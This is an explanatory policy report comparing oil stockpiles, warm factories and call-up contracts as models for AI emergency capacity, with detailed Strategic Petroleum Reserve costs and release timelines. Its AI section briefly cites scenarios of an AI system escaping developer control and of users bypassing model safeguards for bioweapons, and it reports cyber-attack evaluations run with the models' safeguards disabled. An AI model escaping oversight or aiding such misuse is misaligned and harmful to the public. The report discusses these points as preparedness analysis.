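# Strategic reserves and warm production capacity as models for AI emergency capacity

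## What a standing reserve is and how its speed and cost are measured

A standing reserve is a supply of goods, equipment or promised capacity that a government keeps available so that it can respond quickly to an emergency. Examples include crude oil stored in underground caverns, a contract that requires an airline to lend aircraft to the military, and a missile factory that the government pays to stay open in peacetime. Governments have run such reserves for decades. In recent years US officials, researchers and companies have proposed similar reserves for computing, and now for artificial intelligence. The AI reserves would keep chips, expert staff and access to AI models ready for a sudden threat.

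All of these reserves exist because building a response from nothing takes longer than the warning an emergency gives, which is sometimes none. If a flood forecast arrives five days ahead and a factory needs four months to make pumps, no amount of money will get the pumps made in time. With six months' warning, the government could order the pumps then and avoid the expense of storing them. The case for a reserve therefore weakens when warnings get longer or construction gets quicker. It also depends on how much harm the delay would do, because the government starts paying years before anyone knows whether the emergency will come. For that reason, GAO's *Energy Security* (2026), a report by the auditors of the US Congress, likens the national oil reserve to an insurance policy.

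### Five forms of reserve

Most of what governments do falls under five forms.

- A government stock is a quantity of finished goods that the state owns and stores, such as the oil in the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve.
- A call-up commitment is a private firm's contractual promise to hand over capacity when the government activates it; Matthews, in *A Model for Building a Civilian Reserve Cyber Corps*, describes the best-known case, the US airlines that have promised aircraft for military airlift.
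- Idle equipment with a small crew is machinery, typically a cargo ship, that the government does not normally operate but keeps in working order with a handful of people on board.
- A warm production line, or warm base, is a factory that runs at a low rate, or keeps its staff and machines in place, so that output can rise quickly.
- Supplies stored nearby, which planners call pre-positioning, are goods that a government places close to where it expects to need them, for instance water and tents in a warehouse behind a hurricane coast.

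The forms overlap, and governments combine them. A stock can be delivered quickly but runs out, while a production line can keep supplying more but needs time to speed up. A line that has stopped altogether (a cold base) needs new equipment, new workers or fresh safety approvals before it makes anything. A country is vulnerable when it has a modest stock and no line able to replace it in time. Senator Roger Wicker described that position in a hearing statement to the U.S. Congress. He warned that critical systems would run out within days in a large war, and that industry could not replace several kinds of missile and bomb as fast as the forces lost them, because nobody had planned or invested for a surge.

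### The stages of response time

Response time has four stages. Detection lasts from the start of the emergency until someone with responsibility recognises it. Decision lasts from then until activation, the official order to use the reserve. Officials can shorten this stage by agreeing in advance on a trigger, a condition that must hold before they may, or must, give the order. Time to first delivery runs from the order until the first useful unit reaches a user. A server that nobody has permission to log into does not count as useful. The final stage is the climb to full rate, the highest output or delivery rate that the arrangement is designed to sustain.

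Time to first delivery is the easiest of these measures to test and quote, but it can mislead badly on its own. In a hypothetical case, contamination shuts down a region's water supply, and the region needs 12,000 filter units. Officials take five days to notice, and ministers take three more to order activation. The reserve, a warm factory, delivers its first filters two days after the order. Output starts at 10 filters a day and rises evenly over the next 90 days to a full rate of 210.

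A distant government depot, by contrast, already holds all 12,000 filters. Opening it and arranging transport takes 20 days, whereas the factory needs two days to start. The depot then ships 210 filters a day.

| Days after activation | Filters from the factory | Filters from the depot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 0 |
| 24 | 760 | 840 |
| 32 | 1,300 | 2,520 |
| 62 | 4,600 | 8,820 |
| 78 | 7,200 | 12,000 |
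| 102 | 12,000 | 12,000 |

A month into production, the factory has met about a tenth of the need. It finishes on day 102, 110 days after the contamination began. The depot overtakes the factory on day 24 and finishes more than three weeks earlier.

The arithmetic is simple enough to write down. Let L be the time to first delivery, N the number of units needed, R the full rate, r the starting rate and T the length of the climb. If the need is large enough that the climb ends before the job does, the last unit arrives on day

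L + N/R + (T/2)(1 − r/R).

For the factory this comes to 2 + 57 + 43 = 102 days, of which the start-up takes two days and the slow climb adds 43. Halving the climb would therefore save about three weeks, compared with one day for halving the start-up time.

A quick start is still valuable. If the first 150 filters go to hospitals, the factory is the better reserve for the first three weeks, and those may be the weeks in which people die. A small store nearby can also supply the early units while the factory speeds up. With 2,100 filters in a local warehouse, the region would have at once what the factory needs 39 days to make, and deliveries would finish ten days sooner. A planner needs to compare the whole curve of deliveries with the dates by which each part of the need becomes urgent.

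### Holding cost, activation cost and refill cost

Holding cost is the yearly cost of keeping an unused reserve ready, including interest on the money tied up in it. Suppose each filter in the local warehouse costs £5,000. The 2,100 filters then tie up £10.5 million, which costs £420,000 a year at 4% interest. Rent, guards, inspection and replacing worn-out filters might add £580,000, bringing the holding cost to £1 million a year. If the region draws on the warehouse once in 15 years, it will have paid £15 million in holding costs for that one use, well over the price of the filters.

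Activation cost is the extra expense of using the reserve, such as freight, overtime, fuel and payments to firms. It also includes the loss of ordinary work that stops, which rarely shows up in a budget. Under a proposal for a national computing reserve in the United States, for example, scientists would lose machine time whenever the computers were needed for an emergency. OODA Loop, a technology and security news site, lists delays to other science and engineering projects among the drawbacks of diverting computers and people.

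Refill cost is what it takes to restore the reserve after an emergency. Prices may still be high, since the emergency has usually driven up demand for whatever the reserve held. Refilling also takes time, and if a second emergency comes before it is finished, the reserve will be only partly full. GAO notes that the US oil reserve is designed to release oil about six times faster than it can take oil in.

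The split among these costs depends on the form of reserve. A stock is expensive to hold. A call-up commitment looks cheap by comparison, because the airline keeps flying its aircraft for paying customers and nothing needs refilling when the aircraft return. The expense comes on activation, and some of it falls on passengers and shippers who lose their seats and cargo space. With a warm factory, much of the holding cost is included in the high price of each item it makes at a low rate, though the government does get the items. Comparing the forms on holding cost alone makes call-up commitments look very attractive, perhaps more so than they deserve.

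### What an AI emergency could be

*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), a study of the US federal government's readiness, is an early statement of the idea. It defines emergency preparedness as efforts to predict, detect or prevent "time-sensitive AI-related emergencies", with threats to national security in mind. Gradual job losses or a slow decline in the quality of news could do great harm, but they would not be time-sensitive. An AI emergency is a serious threat from an AI system's capabilities, theft or misuse that develops faster than a government could build a response from nothing. AI emergency capacity is the staff, access to models, prepared measures and compute that the government keeps ready for such an emergency. Compute means the specialised chips, data centres and power needed to train and use AI models.

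Wasil and colleagues describe three scenarios as illustrations rather than forecasts. In the first, a company uses an AI system to speed up its own AI research and loses control of it over a few days to a few months. In the second, a foreign state steals a powerful model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. In the third, users get around the safeguards of a publicly released model and use it to develop biological weapons. For the loss of control, they say the government should halt the system's development, secure its weights and convene experts within the first 48 hours, with later steps taking weeks to years.

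A reserve can only help with harm that can still be prevented or contained when its first delivery arrives. This limits its use in the theft scenario, where the government has few options once the model weights have been stolen. The study therefore puts most of the effort in that scenario into prevention.

China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

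The clearest recent case of a sudden change comes from computer security. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts (AI Security Institute, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). The institute then built harder networks. By 1 December two OpenAI models had completed the attack on the hardest, which had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 runs out of 12,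 according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were fighting back, so the result shows the models' capabilities rather than what a member of the public could do with them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also found a large jump on a separate set of attack scenarios, where average success rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra.

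A jump in AI capability in the laboratory shortens the warning time before an emergency and shows how poorly officials can judge how much time remains. In November 2025 the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, and The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the next models substantially exceeded that pace.

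Detection of real attacks lagged too. As of 3 November 2026, experts had not yet seen attackers exploit more weaknesses to match the surge in weaknesses that companies were finding (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks, which it dated back to September. The two statements are about slightly different things, but the public warning seems to have come roughly two months after the rise began. The attackers were using cheap open models and well-known weaknesses (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*), so they did not need the strongest systems.

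### Why planners for AI look to older reserves

The main reason to hold a reserve is that an emergency may give less warning than it takes to build new compute. In a letter to congressional leaders, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, argued that leading models improve within months while new compute takes much longer to bring into service. OpenAI has an interest in government spending on compute, but CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, finds that AI companies want more chips and data centres than their suppliers can deliver. A government that waited for an emergency before ordering would have to queue behind those companies. Katie Caroll, a Space Force fellow at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that faster access to commercial chips could decide whether the military retrains a critical model in days or in weeks.

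Governments cannot easily forecast what they will need in a crisis. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations failed to anticipate that people without symptoms would spread COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that governments should prepare abilities that are useful across many possible crises, instead of preparing only for the likeliest one. In a pilot, the team assessed which abilities a government could use within the timescale of various AI crises. They judged that in the vast majority of cases it could not do so without preparation. The results were somewhat better for cyber and biological crises, because existing agencies could improvise part of the response. These findings are closer to informed opinion than to measurement, because the team rated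 only 13 of 65 abilities, each at most twice.

Older reserves also provide contracts, legal powers and a record of what went wrong, which the planners of a new AI programme would otherwise have to work out themselves. Planners have not settled on one model. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Strategic Computing Reserve* (2021), a White House blueprint for emergency computing, cites the airlines' call-up programme and the US Merchant Marine as analogues, according to OODA Loop. The federal pilot office that followed was inspired by a government stockpile, according to NITRD, the programme that coordinates federal computing research. Matthews wants to recruit civilian cyber experts through a programme like the airlines', and Lehane compares compute with the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. These are different forms of reserve, and their costs fall at different times. A government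 that owns the chips pays for them every year, whether or not anything happens, while one that relies on a cloud company's promise pays far less until it has to take the machines away from paying customers.

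## How the Strategic Petroleum Reserve stores oil, and what upkeep costs

Congress created the Strategic Petroleum Reserve in 1975, after oil embargoes hurt the United States, which then relied heavily on imported crude. The federal government owns the oil, the caverns and the pumps, and the Energy Department hires a contractor to run them. Taxpayers therefore pay the whole holding cost, and no private owner has a business reason to maintain the equipment between emergencies.

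### Storing oil in salt

The reserve stores its oil in 60 caverns at four sites near the Texas and Louisiana coast. Engineers made the caverns by dissolving holes in natural salt domes, thousands of feet underground. Each cavern connects to the surface through one to three wells.

To get oil out, operators pump water from a nearby river or lake to the bottom of a cavern. Oil floats on water, so the rising water pushes it up the well and into pipelines that lead to refineries and tanker terminals. To refill the cavern, they pump oil back in, which forces out the water, now brine. They have to inject the brine deep underground or pipe it out to sea, and this can delay refilling. In December 2025, trouble with brine disposal limited one site, West Hackberry, to about half its design filling rate.

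The designers prioritized fast release. The four sites have a combined design rate of 4.415 million barrels a day for withdrawal and 0.785 million for filling. Withdrawing oil at the full rate for 90 days would remove about 396 million barrels, and replacing them at the design filling rate would take almost 17 months.

Each use also wears the caverns. The incoming water dissolves more salt, so the caverns grow and the walls between them get thinner. The department built its caverns to stay stable through five full drawdowns. At the end of 2024, 47 of the 60 had at least four left, according to Sandia National Laboratories, the federal laboratory that advises on the geology. At the smallest site, Bayou Choctaw, three of the six had only one left. Repeated small withdrawals can leave a cavern badly shaped, because the water dissolves the same part of it each time. Sandia's experts told GAO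 that the very large release of 2022 improved the shape of some caverns.

### The design standard, and what the sites could deliver

The department's criteria require oil to start flowing within 13 days of a presidential decision and to reach the maximum rate within 15. The reserve must then be able to sustain 4.4 million barrels a day for up to 90 days. Most of the allowed delay comes before the first delivery, whereas most of the warm factory's delay in the filter example comes during the climb to full rate.

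The maximum rate of 4.4 million barrels a day dates from 1996, when the United States was becoming more dependent on foreign oil. The country has been a net exporter of petroleum since 2020, but the department has never assessed whether that rate is still right. It does estimate the rate the sites could achieve in practice, and GAO published the figures for December 2025.

| Site | Oil stored (million barrels) | Drawdown: actual / design (million barrels a day) | Filling: actual / design (million barrels a day) |
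|---|---|---|---|
| Bryan Mound | 184 | 1.500 / 1.500 | 0.225 / 0.225 |
| Big Hill | 90 | 0 / 1.100 | 0 / 0.225 |
| West Hackberry | 88 | 0.750 / 1.300 | 0.110 / 0.225 |
| Bayou Choctaw | 51 | 0.450 / 0.515 | 0.105 / 0.110 |
| Total | 413 | 2.700 / 4.415 | 0.440 / 0.785 |

The reserve could thus release oil at 61% of its design rate and take it in at 56%. Construction had put Big Hill out of service, and the department expected to finish the work during 2026. Low stock limited drawdown at West Hackberry and Bayou Choctaw, so a half-empty reserve also releases oil more slowly.

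The stock has since fallen much further, to 270.5 million barrels on 27 November 2026 (Jeles, 2026, *US strategic petroleum reserve nears 1982 record low amid global oil-market pressures*). If every pump worked, the reserve could sustain its full design rate for 61 days, and somewhat less in practice, because the original plan assumed that operators could extract at most 90% of a site's oil.

Commercial pipelines and terminals also limit how fast oil can leave the reserve. In late 2025 they could carry away about 3.35 million barrels a day, roughly three-quarters of the design drawdown rate, mainly because American producers now use much of the capacity. The limit would probably loosen in a physical shortage, when those pipelines would have spare capacity. It matters more when oil is still flowing but the price has jumped, which is the kind of emergency the reserve has mostly faced recently.

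### What it costs to hold a barrel

Congress gave the reserve $213.4 million for fiscal year 2025 and $206.3 million for 2026, according to the *FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, which supports the Department of Energy's budget request. The reserve also received $213.4 million for 2024, according to the department's *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025). The money covers maintenance, work on the wells, guards and federal staff, but not oil purchases.

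The holding cost also includes interest on the value of the oil. The department has put the price of 250 million barrels at about $20 billion, which is $80 a barrel. At 4% interest, the rate in the filter example, and with the 413.5 million barrels in store at the end of 2025:

- upkeep: $206.3 million ÷ 413.5 million barrels = $0.50 per barrel
- interest: $80 × 0.04 = $3.20 per barrel
- holding cost: $3.70 per barrel per year, or about $1.5 billion for the whole stock

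The appropriation is therefore only about a seventh of the total. The total depends heavily on the assumed oil price and interest rate. Each $10 increase in the oil price adds 40 cents a barrel, and each additional percentage point of interest adds 80 cents. The government also gains or loses money on the oil itself as the price changes. A $10 fall would reduce the value of the stock by $4.1 billion, which is equivalent to 20 years of appropriations.

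Upkeep per barrel rises as the reserve empties, because wells and fences need about the same care however much oil the caverns hold. The 2026 appropriation comes to 76 cents a barrel for the 270.5 million barrels held in late November. The interest bill has not shrunk in proportion to the stock either. The year's emergency release took the form of exchanges, and oil companies agreed in October to borrow the last 40 million barrels or so, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Oil stocks in U.S. strategic petroleum reserve fall to lowest level* (2026). The companies will return more oil than they borrowed, but until then the government has money tied up in oil it cannot use.

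Even the 50 cents understates what the sites need, because it leaves out a $1.4 billion repair project that the department paid for by selling oil. The project's cost adds $56 million a year, or 14 cents a barrel, when spread over the 25 years of extra life it was supposed to provide.

### A repair project that kept shrinking

In 2014 the department found that much of the reserve's equipment had reached or passed its 25-year design life. The department had put off maintenance for 15 years because budgets were tight. In 2015 Congress authorised oil sales to pay for repairs. The department planned a life extension project at all four sites to restore the full 4.4 million barrels a day.

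In December 2016 the department expected to finish the work between fiscal years 2022 and 2024. By May 2026 it was aiming for early 2028, and for three sites instead of four. To stay under the $1.4 billion cap, it had dropped West Hackberry, a plant for removing gas from the oil, and most of the security upgrades at two other sites. It was also paying to store tens of millions of dollars' worth of equipment it had bought for work it later cancelled.

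Some of the finished work was poor. At Bayou Choctaw the contractor installed valve controls too high to reach without a ladder, and the supports under some new pipes are bending. The contractor was not to blame for everything, since the pandemic raised costs and the 2022 release disrupted construction. GAO also points to a shortage of federal staff with experience of large building projects, and to a contract under which one company designed the work, built it and checked its quality.

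In December 2025, the department estimated that its backlog of major maintenance outside the project would cost about $230 million. It had spent an average of slightly more than $11 million a year on such work from 2014 to 2025. At that pace, clearing the backlog would take about 21 years, assuming nothing else broke. The department says the backlog is similar in scale to the one that prompted the project in 2014. The new pumps and pipes are improvements, but a decade of work has not reduced the backlog, partly because jobs cut from the project were added back to it.

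A July 2025 law added $218 million for repairs. The department plans to spend much of that on equipment for refilling the reserve, and estimates that it needs $650 million for this equipment.

The reserve has had 16 major equipment failures since 2013. In January 2026 a crude oil pipe at Bryan Mound split and spilled nearly 170 barrels. The life extension project had included work at that site but had not replaced the pipe.

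### Ageing wells and gassy oil

The caverns are mostly in good condition, but the wells that reach them are not. Oil and gas wells have an average design life of 20 to 30 years, and all but one of the reserve's wells are at least 38 years old. A 2023 survey at Big Hill found moderate to severe deformation in the steel casing of more than 70% of the wells. Crews can line a damaged well, and have lined 12 of the 28 there, but a second liner would restrict the flow. Most caverns at West Hackberry have only one well, so if it fails, crews can't reach the oil until they drill another. The life extension project was going to add second wells there, but the department cut the site from the project.

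A failed well can be expensive. One at Bryan Mound ruptured without warning in May 2024, and the department and its advisers estimated the loss at up to 400,000 barrels. At $80 a barrel, that is $32 million, about twice what the department spent in an average year looking after all its caverns and wells. Later that year, Sandia concluded that wells were deforming and failing faster than the repair programme could fix them with its current funding.

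The other problem is gas. As oil slowly warms underground, its vapour pressure (how readily it gives off gas) rises, and it can release toxic and flammable fumes at the surface, especially in summer. Operators can strip the gas out beforehand, cool the oil as it leaves, or blend it with oil already degassed. Stripping keeps the oil acceptable for about ten years. The reserve's last degassing plant finished work at West Hackberry in 2018, and the department then dismantled it because it was worn out. The department cut its replacement from the life extension project. Recent drawdowns have also used up much of the degassed oil available for blending.

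GAO reports that these problems limited how fast the reserve could deliver oil. Each of the four sites delivers low-sulphur and high-sulphur crude, making eight delivery streams in total. In 2023 a committee of specialists from the department, its contractor and Sandia found that seven of the eight could not reach their required maximum rates, because of either vapour pressure or low stock.

The seven streams could still deliver oil, but more slowly than the standard requires. Some of the shortfall came from low stocks rather than decay, since the reserve was near its low point after the 2022 release. That release needed just over a fifth of the maximum rate. A shortfall at the top end would show up only in an emergency larger than any the reserve has yet faced, though the standard was written for such an emergency.

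The December 2025 delivery rates do not account for the gas problem, so they are probably too high for the summer months. Bryan Mound scored 100%, but some of its oil is hard to deliver in hot weather. The committee found that the oil at Bayou Choctaw would be largely undeliverable in the warm months until the department installed chillers, which it had no money for.

Specialists disagree about the remedy. The committee strongly recommended building a new degassing plant at once, and said that chillers could not support large drawdowns at maximum rates across the whole reserve. Some department officials think cheaper measures may be enough, because refiners are getting better at handling gassy oil. The committee has been studying whether the delivery limits could safely be relaxed. In 2022 the department tried one cheaper measure, treating some oil with a chemical additive, but refiners worried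 about its effect on their plants.

### Why upkeep is easy to defer

A worn pump causes no visible harm while the reserve is idle, and the reserve has met every release order of the past decade. A budget official who cuts maintenance therefore saves money this year and most likely sees no failure the next. The resulting repairs come later, often under someone else, and usually cost more than the cuts saved. Officials told GAO that spending too little on prevention predictably causes breakdowns and emergency repairs. They sometimes have to repair a part that they are about to replace anyway.

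When money is short, the Department of Energy can postpone pipe repairs, but it still has to pay guards and staff. The 2026 budget has $23.6 million for security and $2.7 million for major maintenance, though the department had planned to spend about $20 million a year on major maintenance. For 2027, it requested $32.7 million for major maintenance and nearly double the 2026 amount for work on wells. Its total request was $295.1 million. The House Appropriations Committee approved a bill with $225.1 million for the reserve, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026).

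The money also tends to come late. The 2027 fiscal year began in October 2026 under a stopgap measure that runs only to 11 December (Smith 2026, *House Clears FY2027 CR, Now to the President*). Stopgaps normally continue the previous year's funding, so a manager who has asked for 12 major well repairs instead of one cannot safely sign the contracts.

Repairs also reduce readiness. While construction crews worked on Big Hill, the reserve could not release any of the site's 90 million barrels. An official who expects a crisis this year therefore has a good reason to postpone repairs, and will probably have the same reason next year.

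Nobody has decided how large the reserve should be. The department last completed a long-term review in 2016, and Congress has never acted on GAO's 2018 recommendation that it set a target size. Until the 2022 release, the department was considering how to use the storage space that planned sales would empty. Without a target size, it is hard to justify renewing every pump at a site that may soon be half empty.

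GAO suggests that Congress could let the department keep part of its income from oil sales and leased pipelines to pay for upkeep. That would make the funding steadier, but it could also give the reserve's managers a reason to sell oil. Sales to fund the life extension project have already taken 21.8 million barrels from the reserve.

### Sales to raise revenue

Congress has also required sales of oil for purposes unrelated to the reserve. Since 2015 it has passed eight laws that together require the sale of 358.6 million barrels between 2017 and 2031. The Department of Energy reports that it has sold 119 million of those barrels and that Congress has cancelled the sale of another 147 million, which leaves 92.6 million to sell.

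Selling oil from the reserve appeals to Congress because budget rules count the proceeds as receipts that offset spending, according to the National Taxpayers Union, a group that campaigns for lower taxes. A bill that spends $1 billion on roads and orders the sale of $1 billion of oil adds nothing to the deficit on paper, even though the government gives up an asset and would have to pay to replace it. Congress has ordered such sales in a highway law, a medical research law and the 2017 tax cuts.

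There was a case for holding less oil. As a net exporter, the United States no longer has to meet the International Energy Agency's rule that members hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports. It still imports more crude than it exports, but the stock at the end of 2025 equalled 176 days of net crude imports, and even the 270.5 million barrels of late November equal about 116 days. The argument against holding less is that Americans pay world prices for fuel, so a disruption abroad hurts them even if all their own imports arrive. Lawmakers arrived at the figure of 358.6 million barrels one bill at a time, as they needed revenue, rather than through either argument.

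The sales wore out the equipment and shrank the stock. Before 2017 the reserve mostly stood idle. Over the next seven years the department had to sell oil every year from sites where it was also trying to replace the pumps. If it had not sold 119 million barrels to raise revenue, and everything else had stayed the same, the caverns would now hold about 390 million barrels.

After the 2022 release, Congress cancelled 140 million barrels of planned sales. At the same time, it took back $10.4 billion that the Department of Energy had earned from the emergency sales and could have spent on replacement oil. By September 2025 the stock had risen back to 405 million barrels, the level the department had projected in 2018 if all the sales planned through 2027 went ahead.

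The two policies still conflict. The administration that took office in January 2025 wants to fill the reserve to its practical capacity of 680 million barrels, but the law requires the department to sell 92.6 million barrels by 2031. Before the 2026 release, the department estimated that the purchases would cost about $20 billion. Congress has provided $171 million, enough for about two million barrels.

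## How fast oil reached the market in the releases of 1991 to 2026

The United States has released oil from the reserve five times in coordination with other members of the International Energy Agency (IEA). Most of the dates for the first four releases come from the Department of Energy's *History of SPR Releases*. The department counts its 2022 emergency sales as one release, although the IEA counts two actions that year, according to Energy Factbook's *U.S. Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (2026).

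| Release | Barrels (million) | Order | First delivery | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1991, Gulf War | 17.3 | 16 January | 5 February (day 20) | 3 April (day 77) |
| 2005, Hurricane Katrina | 11.0 | 2 September | 26 September (day 24) | not listed |
| 2011, war in Libya | 30.6 | 23 June | week of 17 July (day 24) | by 2 September (day 71) |
| 2022, war in Ukraine | 180.0 | 1 March, enlarged later that month | not listed | not listed |
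| 2026, war with Iran | 172 ordered | 11 March | 20 March (day 9) | last deliveries due in December |

### Three weeks to the first barrel

In 1991, 2005 and 2011, the first oil moved 20 to 24 days after the order, although the design standard is 13 days. In the reserve's test sales, it took 23 days in 1985, 22 in 1990 and 19 in 2014.

Selling the oil took most of that time. In 1991 the department published its sales notice within 12 hours of the president's order. It then waited 11 days for offers and took two more to choose among them, and the first oil left six days later. In 2011 the department took 18 days to award contracts. It scheduled deliveries for August but met some buyers' requests for July. Buyers choose their delivery dates and arrange transport, so the pumps may have been ready well before the first oil left.

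The delay mattered most in 2011, when the IEA planned to put 60 million barrels on the market within 30 days. By the thirtieth day the United States had scheduled deliveries of only 4.4 million of its 30.6 million barrels, or 14%, according to the Department of Energy's *Summary of 2011 SPR Sale*. In 1991 the last oil arrived five weeks after President George H. W. Bush ordered a ceasefire.

Exchanges with individual refiners have been much faster. Hurricane Katrina came ashore on 29 August 2005. The department approved the first loan request within 24 hours, according to its archived page *spr drawdown*, and delivered the first oil on 3 September, more than three weeks before the first oil from the Katrina sale. In 2008 it received its first request the day after Hurricane Gustav and delivered oil a week later. It kept delivering oil into October, although Gustav and a second hurricane had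 damaged some of its sites and cut their power.

These loans need no auction, because a refiner that has lost its usual supply asks the department for a specific quantity. They are also small. The Katrina loans totaled 9.8 million barrels, and those after Hurricane Harvey in 2017 totaled 5.2 million.

### The 2022 release

In March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Biden ordered the department to release about 1 million barrels a day for six months. The department delivered 180 million barrels, 31% of the oil then in storage. That year it also supplied 38 million barrels for a sale that Congress had required and almost 2 million for an emergency exchange.

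The order set the release rate at little more than a fifth of the design rate. At the design rate, the same oil would have left the reserve in 41 days. Even the busiest week averaged 1.2 million barrels a day, according to Argus Media's *US to release 172mn bl from SPR* (2026), so the release left most of the design capacity untested.

Crews made repeated emergency repairs to leaking pumps and pipes, including a water pipe at West Hackberry. Staff worked extra hours, and managers postponed construction and negotiated with commercial terminals to make room for the oil. GAO found that the department met the order without a major equipment failure or an oil spill. Argus Media puts the resulting repairs at tens of millions of dollars, which is at least two years of the reserve's average spending on major maintenance. This expense is part of the activation cost, even though it came after the oil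 had left the reserve.

Department officials told GAO that the drawdown had shown it would be risky to attempt another like it soon. The department has never formally reviewed the release, although it did review much smaller test sales. Officials agreed that a review would be useful but said other work had taken priority. When President Trump ordered a faster release four years later, planners had no formal assessment of what had limited the previous one.

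### The 2026 release by date

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026 and disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried around a fifth of the world's oil. On 11 March the IEA's members agreed to release 400 million barrels, and Trump ordered 172 million from the US reserve. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said delivery would take about 120 days. That required an average of 1.4 million barrels a day, more than in the reserve's best week of 2022.

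The department asked for bids on 13 March and closed bidding on 17 March. It awarded the first contracts and began shipping on 20 March, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Begins Delivering SPR Barrels at Record Speeds* (2026). The nine days from order to first delivery were far fewer than in any earlier sale. A week later, however, the stock had fallen by less than 400,000 barrels, about 0.2% of the order, according to weekly figures collected by Bud's Offshore Energy (2026), an industry blog.

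The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the government's energy statistics agency, reports the reserve's stock every week. The table compares the fall in that stock with the amount companies had contracted to borrow.

| Week ending | Stock (million barrels) | Fall since 6 March (million) | Fall as share of 172 million | Under contract (million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 415.4 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
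| 27 March | 415.1 | 0.4 | 0.2% | 45 |
| 24 April | 397.9 | 17.5 | 10% | 80 |
| 15 May | 374 | 41 | 24% | 133 |
| 10 July | 316.5 | 98.9 | 58% | 134 |
| 21 August | 289.7 | 125.7 | 73% | 134 |
| 16 October | 282.7 | 132.7 | 77% | 134 |
| 27 November | 270.5 | 145.0 | 84% | 172 |

The planned 120 days ended on 9 July. By the next day the stock had fallen by 98.9 million barrels since early March, so the department had delivered roughly 58% of the order. Counted from the first shipment, the 120 days ended on 18 July. The stock on 17 July was 311.4 million barrels, according to the EIA's *Weekly Stocks* (2026), so the share delivered by then was 60%.

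These shares are approximate because the weekly stock is a net figure. Oil arriving from department purchases or companies' repayments of old loans offsets some of the oil that leaves. In the week of the first shipments, the stock rose by 20,000 barrels. The late figures may also include oil from a separate sale of up to 4 million barrels, which the administration announced in October after a hurricane. The error before then was probably small. At the end of October, BNN Bloomberg reported a stock of 282.2 million barrels, 133.2 million below the level in early March. Companies had contracted for almost exactly that amount before the final round.

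The Department of Energy offered the last 40 million barrels on 29 September, nearly three months after the planned end date. In the announcement, *The United States Energy Department Continues Execution of Strategic Reserve Release Commitments* (2026), Wright complained that several European members had released only a fraction of what they had pledged. The department made the final awards on 29 October, with deliveries due in November and December.

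### Pumps, contracts and buyers

On 10 July the release was about 73 million barrels short of its target. Companies had not agreed to borrow 38 million of those barrels. They had signed contracts for the other 35 million, but the oil had not yet left the reserve.

Demand was weak from the start. In March the department offered 86 million barrels and companies took 45.2 million. The low uptake surprised the market, according to Bloomberg's *First US Oil Barrels From Emergency Release to Hit Market* (2026), because Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was trading above $100 a barrel. Companies took a larger share of two smaller offers in April, 8.5 million of 10 million barrels and then about 26 million of 30 million. In May they took 53.3 million of 92.5 million. In June only the trading firm Vitol took any oil, 500,000 of the 40 million barrels offered.

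A high oil price alone does not make borrowing worthwhile, because the borrower has to give back more oil than it received. Let P be the price when a company borrows a barrel, F the price when it returns the oil, and p the premium in extra barrels. Leaving aside interest and shipping, the company gains only if

P > (1 + p) × F.

With oil at $100 and a premium of 25%, a buyer gains if the later price is below $80. A buyer who expects $90 would do better to leave the oil in the cavern, however short supply is today.

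The June offer came as Washington and Tehran were nearing an understanding, which they reached on 18 June. The research firm ClearView Partners, quoted in S&P Global's *US strategic oil reserve falls to lowest level since 1983* (2026), suggested that bidders expected the strait to reopen and the gap between current and later prices to narrow. That explanation fits the arithmetic. Tension and attacks on shipping returned in July, but the department did not make another offer until late September.

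By 24 April companies had contracted for about 80 million barrels. *DOE has released 17.5 million barrels from the Strategic Petroleum Reserve* (Peterson, 2026) put the amount released at less than a quarter of that, so lack of demand cannot explain the slow start. Construction had closed the Big Hill site, and the department did not offer oil from it until 30 April. Ships may also have been scarce. In May the department pointed borrowers to a partial waiver of the Jones Act, the law that reserves cargo between US ports for American ships.

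The release then sped up. *Record oil draw from US emergency reserve* (McCartney and Somasekhar, 2026) reported that a record 9.9 million barrels left the reserve in the week ending 15 May. That is 1.4 million barrels a day, the average rate the original plan needed for 17 weeks, but the reserve reached it for only one week. It is also about half the rate that the department thought its sites could achieve in December 2025.

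By early July the flow had dropped to 3 million barrels a week, with 35 million barrels under contract still undelivered. The reserve had moved three times as much in a week in May, so the buyers' delivery schedules are a more likely cause of the drop than limits on pumping. Traffic through Hormuz had partly recovered by then, so refiners needed the oil less urgently. A problem at a single site could still have delayed some of the oil.

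In earlier sales, the department's rules and the type of oil mattered more. In 1991 the department offered 33.75 million barrels and received bids from 26 companies, but it accepted only bids above 97.5% of the benchmark price. It sold barely half the oil, mainly because companies bid too little for the high-sulphur crude. The energy secretary said he did not want bargain hunters to profit at taxpayers' expense. That aim is reasonable in an ordinary sale, but in an emergency a price floor keeps oil off the market.

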